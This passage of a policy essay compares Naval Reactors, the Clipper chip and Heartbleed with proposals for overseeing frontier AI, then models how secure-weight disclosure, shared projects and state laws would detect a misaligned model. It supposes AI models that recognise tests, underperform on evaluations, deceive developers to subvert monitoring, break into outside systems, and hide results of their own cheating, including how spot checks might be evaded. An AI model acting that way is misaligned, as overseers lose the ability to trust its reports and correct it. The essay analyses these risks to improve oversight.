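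The best evidence that a closed state programme can manage a dangerous technology well comes from Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. Critics of a single AI project would object to almost every part of how it is organised. It has a single director, who serves for eight years, and it is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal. It also sets and enforces its own safety standards, according to NR-HA, a website for the programme's alumni.

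Yet the safety record is excellent. The NNSA, the federal agency that includes the programme, counted more than 5,900 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident or any release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Outsiders have checked parts of this claim. The Environmental Protection Agency and state governments have done their own surveys around the ships and bases. Yale researchers studied about 76,000 people assigned to submarines, and Johns Hopkins researchers studied more than 70,000 shipyard workers. According to the programme's own *Protection of People*, neither research team found a cancer risk linked to radiation.

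The programme faced a harder test in 1991, when Congress's auditors investigated allegations that it had overexposed employees to radiation, built unsafe reactors and mishandled asbestos and waste. The chairman of a House subcommittee had requested the investigation, and was also worried about the programme's "historically limited external oversight" (GAO 1991). The auditors found adequate procedures for protecting workers and the environment. They had often told Congress about problems elsewhere in the Energy Department (DOE), and their witness said it was a pleasure to discuss "a positive program in DOE" (GAO 1991).

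The programme did leave hazards to clean up. It had approved $68 million to remove or stabilise asbestos over ten years, and in 2026 it estimated that its clean-up liabilities at four sites totalled $6.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM, but risk involved* (2026).

The Energy Department also ran other closed nuclear programmes with much worse reputations, so secrecy alone can't explain either result. Two features of the naval programme probably helped a great deal. The people who set the standards stayed responsible for the reactors for decades, so they couldn't pass a bad design to someone else. Outsiders could also check for radioactivity in harbours by sampling the water and mud, without learning how the reactors worked. The programme still publishes such measurements, most recently in the Department of Energy's *Environmental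 Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (2026).

The navy's record of 5,900 reactor-years without an accident shows only that the true rate is probably below 3/5,900, or about one accident in 2,000 reactor-years. A programme would need about 30,000 accident-free reactor-years to show from experience alone that it met the nuclear industry's standard of at most one large core meltdown in 10,000 years, so the navy also has to rely on engineering analysis. A frontier AI project would not have enough years of operation or, at present, the engineering analysis.

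### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the American government announced an encryption chip called Clipper, with a built-in way for police to listen. Before each call, the chips sent a short block of data containing the call's key, locked with another key that the government held. An agent with a warrant could intercept the block, unlock it and decrypt the call. The receiving chip checked the block and would not decrypt anything if the check failed, so users couldn't leave the block out.

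The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. To reassure the public, the government gave five outside experts classified access. They reported in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) that there was no significant risk of anyone breaking the cipher. A full evaluation would have taken many person-years, which they didn't have, so they concentrated on reviewing how the NSA had designed and tested Skipjack. They left the rest of the system for a later report.

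The flaw that made the front page was in the rest of the system. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had no access to the secret design, but he could experiment with a working device. He found that the check meant to make users send the block of data was so short that a user could find a fake block by trial and error. The other chip would accept the fake, but the police could not use it.

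The *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from NIST, the government's standards institute, replied that the flaw didn't expose anyone's conversations to strangers. Blaze had already said this, and had also noted that his method could take 28 minutes, too long for setting up a phone call. NIST added that government researchers had already known that a determined user could defeat the police feature, and had accepted this. If that is true, insiders found the weakness first and Blaze's main contribution was to make it public. That still mattered, because the public was being asked to judge the system without knowing about a weakness its designers knew about.

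Blaze's success depended on a good deal of help, as he recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). The NSA gave him the device and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish whatever he found. Some executives at AT&T, the only company to make a full product based on the scheme, were unhappy, but his managers at Bell Labs defended him. A less tolerant agency or employer could have stopped the work at several points.

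The cleared experts were right about the question they had answered. After the government declassified Skipjack in June 1998, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues took only several hours to find an attack on a version with 16 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but they did not break the full cipher (*Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, 1998).

Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without his discovery, because a central store of keys would have tempted thieves and software could do the same job more cheaply than a special chip. Few customers wanted Clipper, so it was easy to abandon. People who depend on a frontier model for their work would be much more reluctant to give it up.

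### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts connections for a large share of the world's websites, and anyone can read its code. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a serious flaw, later named Heartbleed. An attacker could send a computer running that version a short message, state that it was much longer, and ask for it back. The computer did not check the stated length and returned up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next in its memory, which could include passwords and secret keys.

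Nobody reported the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL for two years. Neel Mehta of Google found it on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the code, and a Finnish company, Codenomicon, found it independently twelve days later. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues) estimates that the flaw initially affected 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites. It was partly luck that the study found no evidence of attackers using the flaw before OpenSSL announced it on 7 April.

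OpenSSL's code was open, but hardly anyone had the job of checking it. Only one person worked on the project full-time, according to *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014). Its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations, enough to pay a good programmer for roughly 20 hours, by an estimate in ACM Queue. Reading half a million lines of code in that time would mean reading about seven lines a second. The foundation also earned money from contracts, though never more than $1 million a year, according to a letter from its fundraiser reproduced in *economics of free software* (2014). Customers mostly paid for work they wanted done, and few wanted to pay for a search for unknown faults.

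Money wasn't the only problem. Thousands of capable people were free to inspect OpenSSL's code, but almost all of them assumed that someone else was doing it. The code was also so convoluted that, as Wheeler explains, most of the popular tools for finding such flaws would have missed this one. Ordinary tests missed it too, because they mostly check that a program handles correct messages properly, and an attacker sends incorrect ones. A free tool called CQual++ could have found the flaw, but it was hard to use, and nobody seems to have run it on OpenSSL in time.

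After the public warning about Heartbleed, some site operators fixed the flaw quickly and others were slow. All but five of the 100 most popular sites were safe within a day. But attackers began scanning for vulnerable sites within 22 hours, and 3% of the encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. Durumeric and colleagues then wrote to operators of machines that still had the flaw, and those operators were 47% more likely to fix it than operators who weren't contacted. Most people who replied had already known about Heartbleed but had missed those machines, which suggests that even a well-known public warning needs follow-up.

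Companies also paid for more inspection afterwards. The Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere* describes a new fund that paid two of OpenSSL's main developers. That helped, but old faults remained. Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* reports that OpenSSL announced twelve more vulnerabilities in January 2026, all found by an AI system built by the security company AISLE. Three dated from 1998 to 2000, according to AISLE, which sells this kind of work and has a commercial interest in publicising it.

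AISLE's search supports openness, because the company could run a new tool on the code as soon as it had one, without asking permission. But those three flaws had been in public code for about 25 years, so the number of people allowed to inspect something is a very poor guide to how well anyone has inspected it. For frontier AI, Kokotajlo's proposal to give ten thousand researchers access therefore looks incomplete unless somebody pays many of them to use it.

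### Where the comparisons break

AI is most often compared to nuclear weapons, and people calling for a state project usually have the Manhattan Project in mind. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, while the heads of a few companies decide whether to release a powerful model. Nuclear weapons were also never released to the public for customers to adapt to their own purposes, as AI models are. She still thinks the comparison is useful for drawing attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. A single state project would make the two cases more alike, because the president could then control the release of models as well as nuclear launches.

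Gibbons is mainly concerned with people who misuse a model after its release. A misaligned model can cause harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did during testing, so a secret AI project resembles the Sverdlovsk facility more than a weapon in a silo. But AI developers also face commercial pressure that Naval Reactors does not. It has never had to compete for customers, and its director can delay a reactor without losing the market to a rival. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) concludes that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, and the naval programme suggests how much good domestic management can achieve.

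Misalignment strains all five comparisons, because each case had some feature that made the danger easier to find or rule out.

| Case | What helped | Does frontier AI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Physicists could calculate the result in advance | No theory predicts what goals a model will learn |
| Sverdlovsk | Victims and dead livestock lay downwind | Sometimes, when agents leave traces on other people's systems |
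| Naval reactors | Instruments detect radioactivity outside the fence | No instrument measures misalignment |
| Clipper | The chip worked the same way for Blaze as for a customer | Not reliably, because a model may recognise a test |
| Heartbleed | People could read the faulty code | Open weights are available for some models, but nobody can simply read a model's goals from them |

Each year that naval reactors run without an accident is some evidence that they are safe, because a reactor does not behave differently when it is inspected. A long clean record is much weaker evidence of safety for a model that can recognise a test and conceal how it would otherwise behave.

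## Which arrangements combine central control with outside scrutiny?

Naval Reactors kept its designs secret while outsiders sampled the water around its ships. Several people have proposed a similar division for frontier AI, in which a few people hold a model's weights and many others can check how it behaves. They disagree about who should build the model and differ widely on how much outsiders should see.

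### Secure weights and public safety cases

Kokotajlo's compromise would leave the existing developers in place. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, he asks chief executives to say publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Companies would then commit to three kinds of disclosure, or governments would require them:

1. Once its models reached an agreed score on certain tests, a company would publish its best internal results on every capability of interest.
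2. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using internally.
3. The company would publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments. Employees could criticise it online without getting their posts approved.

The researchers would use the models through an interface that let them question a model but not copy its weights. Readers of the safety case could also challenge decisions that go beyond engineering, such as whose orders a model should follow if the company's leaders and the government disagree.

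Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make those decisions. Outsiders could give their views but could not stop a model unless a separate law gave them that power.

The main drawback of publishing safety cases is that hostile groups would learn some things sooner. Kokotajlo expects project leaders and officials to exaggerate this risk, because China will probably know most of it already and arguments about safety do little to help anyone build faster. He doesn't discuss the possibility that later models may train on published safety cases and learn how their developers monitor them, which would give a company good reason to leave some details out.

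The scheme would be easy to undermine. A company could choose tests that its models hadn't yet passed, and a government could classify the results. A model that deliberately performed badly on the tests would also delay publication of the scores.

### One trainer, many sellers

Another design centralises only the most expensive stage of development. A single project would pretrain the largest models and test them for catastrophic risks, and no other Western developer could increase the effective compute used in pretraining. More than five companies would adapt the models, build products and sell access.

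The project itself could not sell anything, so it couldn't charge monopoly prices and would have no profits to spend on lobbying. The companies would compete for customers, but no Western rival would race the project to train the next model. Nobody has yet shown that a government could enforce such narrow limits on a project with the best AI in the country.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compares a version of this arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it under guard to power stations. The project could send its weights to licensed companies or public agencies, which would adapt the model for their own countries. Inspectors would check that nobody copied the model or trained it to do something dangerous.

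Companies with the model's weights could examine it much more closely than ordinary customers can. They would also have a commercial reason to look for faults, though a company with only one supplier might hesitate to embarrass it. More than five teams would inspect a single model. But if that model was misaligned, every company's product would inherit the flaw, and no independently trained Western system would be available to counter it.

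Another weakness of the design is that the central project would train its own AI research agents and wouldn't necessarily share them with the companies. Outsiders would then have the least access to the systems helping to build the next model, where misalignment matters most. A government could partly fix this by requiring the project to give auditors the research agents before using them. This would be a narrower form of Patel's rule on public deployment.

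Each company could switch off its own copy of the model, but only the project or its government could halt training. That government could also undo the arrangement by letting the project sell its own products or keeping the best models for itself.

### Projects shared between countries

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international satellite organisation. Forethought published it in January as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

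The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Members could not train a model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved the training and checked that the model wouldn't become able to automate AI research.

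Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to agree to unlock them. Forethought included these measures mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had built AGI.

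Countries would vote in proportion to their ownership. The United States would own 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries that kept to the rules 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. The United States could therefore settle ordinary matters alone, but major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

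Without the second condition, the United States could pass decisions without any ally if companies bought the whole 23%. It would then have 52 of at most 77 voting shares, or at least 67.5%, which is enough to meet the first condition. The draft treaty attached to the proposal contains only the first condition. If the second applied too, six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four could block a decision.

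Major decisions would include when to deploy a model and what limits to put on its goals. Using a model internally for research isn't clearly one of them. The United States could probably allow that on its own, as long as it followed a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes.

Belfield would give allies less formal power. His US-led partnership would resemble the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies share costs and companies do much of the work. The American government would make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could object or leave. The data centres would be in the United States, and American agencies would run their security.

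He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities:

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Secure | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safe | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Unlikely to worsen a race | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Peaceful | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasible | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

These are Belfield's judgments, not measurements. His best argument about detection is that allies who pay for a project would demand to know when a training run starts, how long it will last, how much computing power it uses, and what data it uses. A national project could keep all of this secret. He adds that few people could check claims made under Cold War secrecy, which contributed to false alarms such as the "missile gap" that encouraged the United States to build more weapons.

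Forethought's reasons for preferring an international project to a national one have more to do with power. The other governments could restrain one whose leader became authoritarian, and pooled resources might give the project a longer lead, with more time to pause. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds that if AI improved quickly enough, the first AGI project could become a world government in practice. Shared control and a fixed date for renegotiating the arrangement would then matter a great deal. Compared with regulated companies, an international project would reduce racing and might protect the model weights better, but it would concentrate power and probably innovate less.

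Involving more countries also creates safety risks. Forethought worries that bureaucracy could lead to incompetence and even AI takeover. Each new partner adds people who could leak or spy. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project.

One member of an alliance can later exclude the others. Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, but after the war the United States shut them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb. The kill switches and divided model weights in Forethought's proposal would make this harder to repeat, but the allies in Belfield's proposal would have little protection beyond their control of chips and other supplies.

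In both designs, most of the additional inspectors would be officials bound to secrecy. They would be more independent than the staff of a national project, but they couldn't publish what they found or ask large numbers of outsiders to check it.

### Several companies under common rules

Governments could instead leave several companies competing and make the leader share some of its technology. Hadshar and Davidson proposed this, including the sale of weights trained with a tenth of the effective compute, to keep one company from getting too far ahead. Sharing would also help outsiders look for faults, because competitors have the expertise to examine a rival's weights and a reason to publish anything embarrassing.

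How much competitors could learn about the newest model from the shared weights would depend on how much had changed since the older one. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, for example, the shared weights would be about a year behind. Competitors might find a flaw that both models had, but not one introduced by later training. If they built on the older weights, they could also copy the older model's flaws into their own systems, making it more likely that several systems would fail for the same reason.

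California, New York and the EU have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, places its strictest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. But they have to publish a report on a particular model only when they offer it to outsiders.

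The state learns somewhat more than the public. Companies must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and must report "critical safety incidents". One kind of incident directly involves misalignment: a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Companies must report this if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

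New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition in the rewritten version that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January. The deadlines differ:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe it happened |
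| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the state accepts |
| First public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

Both states keep the companies' reports confidential and will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* confirms this for the New York law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

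SB 53's definition of an incident may be too narrow. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the billion dollars that would count as a catastrophe. The break-in would therefore qualify only under the deception clause, and a lawyer could argue that it didn't show enough additional risk. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credits SB 53 with generating evidence for later policy but says California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

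The EU has stronger powers on paper. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address the risk of losing human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives them one way to show that they comply.

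These powers did not help Europe with the July break-in. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

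There is little public evidence of whether companies obey these laws, partly because much of what they report is confidential. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for producing "disclosure of intentions" instead of verified compliance. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the regular summaries could become a formality that hides real warnings. In Europe, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the AI Office sent on 24 August. The requests show that regulators have started work, but they do not reveal any findings.

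New York is still setting up its system. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). It has since opened registration for developers, and the attorney general has created an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

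Both states are considering stronger rules. On 18 November, California published recommendations for state safety standards, limits on recursive self-improvement, emergency shutdown powers for the state, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). The announcement mentions no duty to share older weights. In New York, a second RAISE Act would add independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit companies' computing power (StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety* (2026)).

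Common rules could fail in less dramatic ways than a shared project could. Regulators might lack staff, companies might interpret the rules in their favour, or Congress might replace strong state laws with a weaker national one.

### If an internal model began to hide a flaw

Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a developer's best internal model is running experiments to help design its successor. Some of the results show that the model cheats on tests, and it starts leaving those results out of its reports to staff. These are rough estimates of who would notice:

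| Arrangement | Who would probably notice first | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's disclosures | An outside researcher, if the model also behaves this way for outsiders | Within weeks, or never |
| One trainer, many sellers | A company adapting the next model, if that model inherits the flaw | Months |
| A project shared between countries | The staff of the company doing the work | Probably no sooner than today |
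| Several companies under existing laws | The developer's own staff | No sooner than today |
| Any of these, with outside evaluators repeating experiments | The evaluators | Weeks to months |

Kokotajlo's researchers would be likely to find a flaw if the model behaved the same way for everyone. Suppose each of the ten thousand gives it ten research tasks a week, the flaw shows in one task in 1,000, and a researcher recognises it one time in 100. The flaw would appear about 100 times a week, with a 63% chance that at least one researcher recognised it in the first week and a 98% chance within four. But outsiders wouldn't have the company's private code and data. If the model hid results only when it believed it was working on its real successor, they wouldn't see this behaviour even in a million tasks done without that material.

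If one developer trained the models and many companies sold them, the sellers would have to wait for the next model, which the flawed model would have helped to build. They might discover that the new model cheated too, but they would have no record of the experiments that could explain why.

In a shared project, a foreign official with access to a kill switch would need to know when to use it. Belfield expects allies to see risk assessments before training and evaluations before deployment. If the model had supplied the results in those documents, every government would get the same incomplete account.

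Current law has a similar weakness, because the deadlines for reporting an incident start only when the developer learns of it. If staff discovered the missing results on 1 May and judged that they met the legal definition of an incident, they would have to tell New York by 4 May and California by 16 May. The public might see an anonymous summary in January 2028, eleven months after the deception began.

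The missing results would be easier to find if outside evaluators repeated some of the model's experiments without its help. Suppose the model omits or alters the results of 1% of its experiments, and the evaluators repeat 20 random ones each week. They would have an 18% chance of repeating at least one of the affected experiments in the first week, 55% within four weeks and 91% within twelve. Recognising tests wouldn't help the model avoid this check, because it would be doing real work and couldn't predict which experiments the evaluators would choose. It might still avoid detection by hiding only the results of experiments that are too expensive to repeat.

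This requires deep access but few people. METR's small team at Anthropic already worked inside the company, though it reviewed the risk report and did not rerun experiments. California's proposal for independent testing during development could make similar work compulsory. Evaluators could also do this work within a single project, but they would probably need security clearances and might report to the same government that wanted the next model.

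Someone who found the missing results would also need a way to tell people outside the project. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees the law protects. 高 notes that the EU has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers. In a multinational project, an engineer whose American managers ignored a warning might be able to take it to an official from another founding country. Under Forethought's plan, that country's leaders would also have access to a kill switch.
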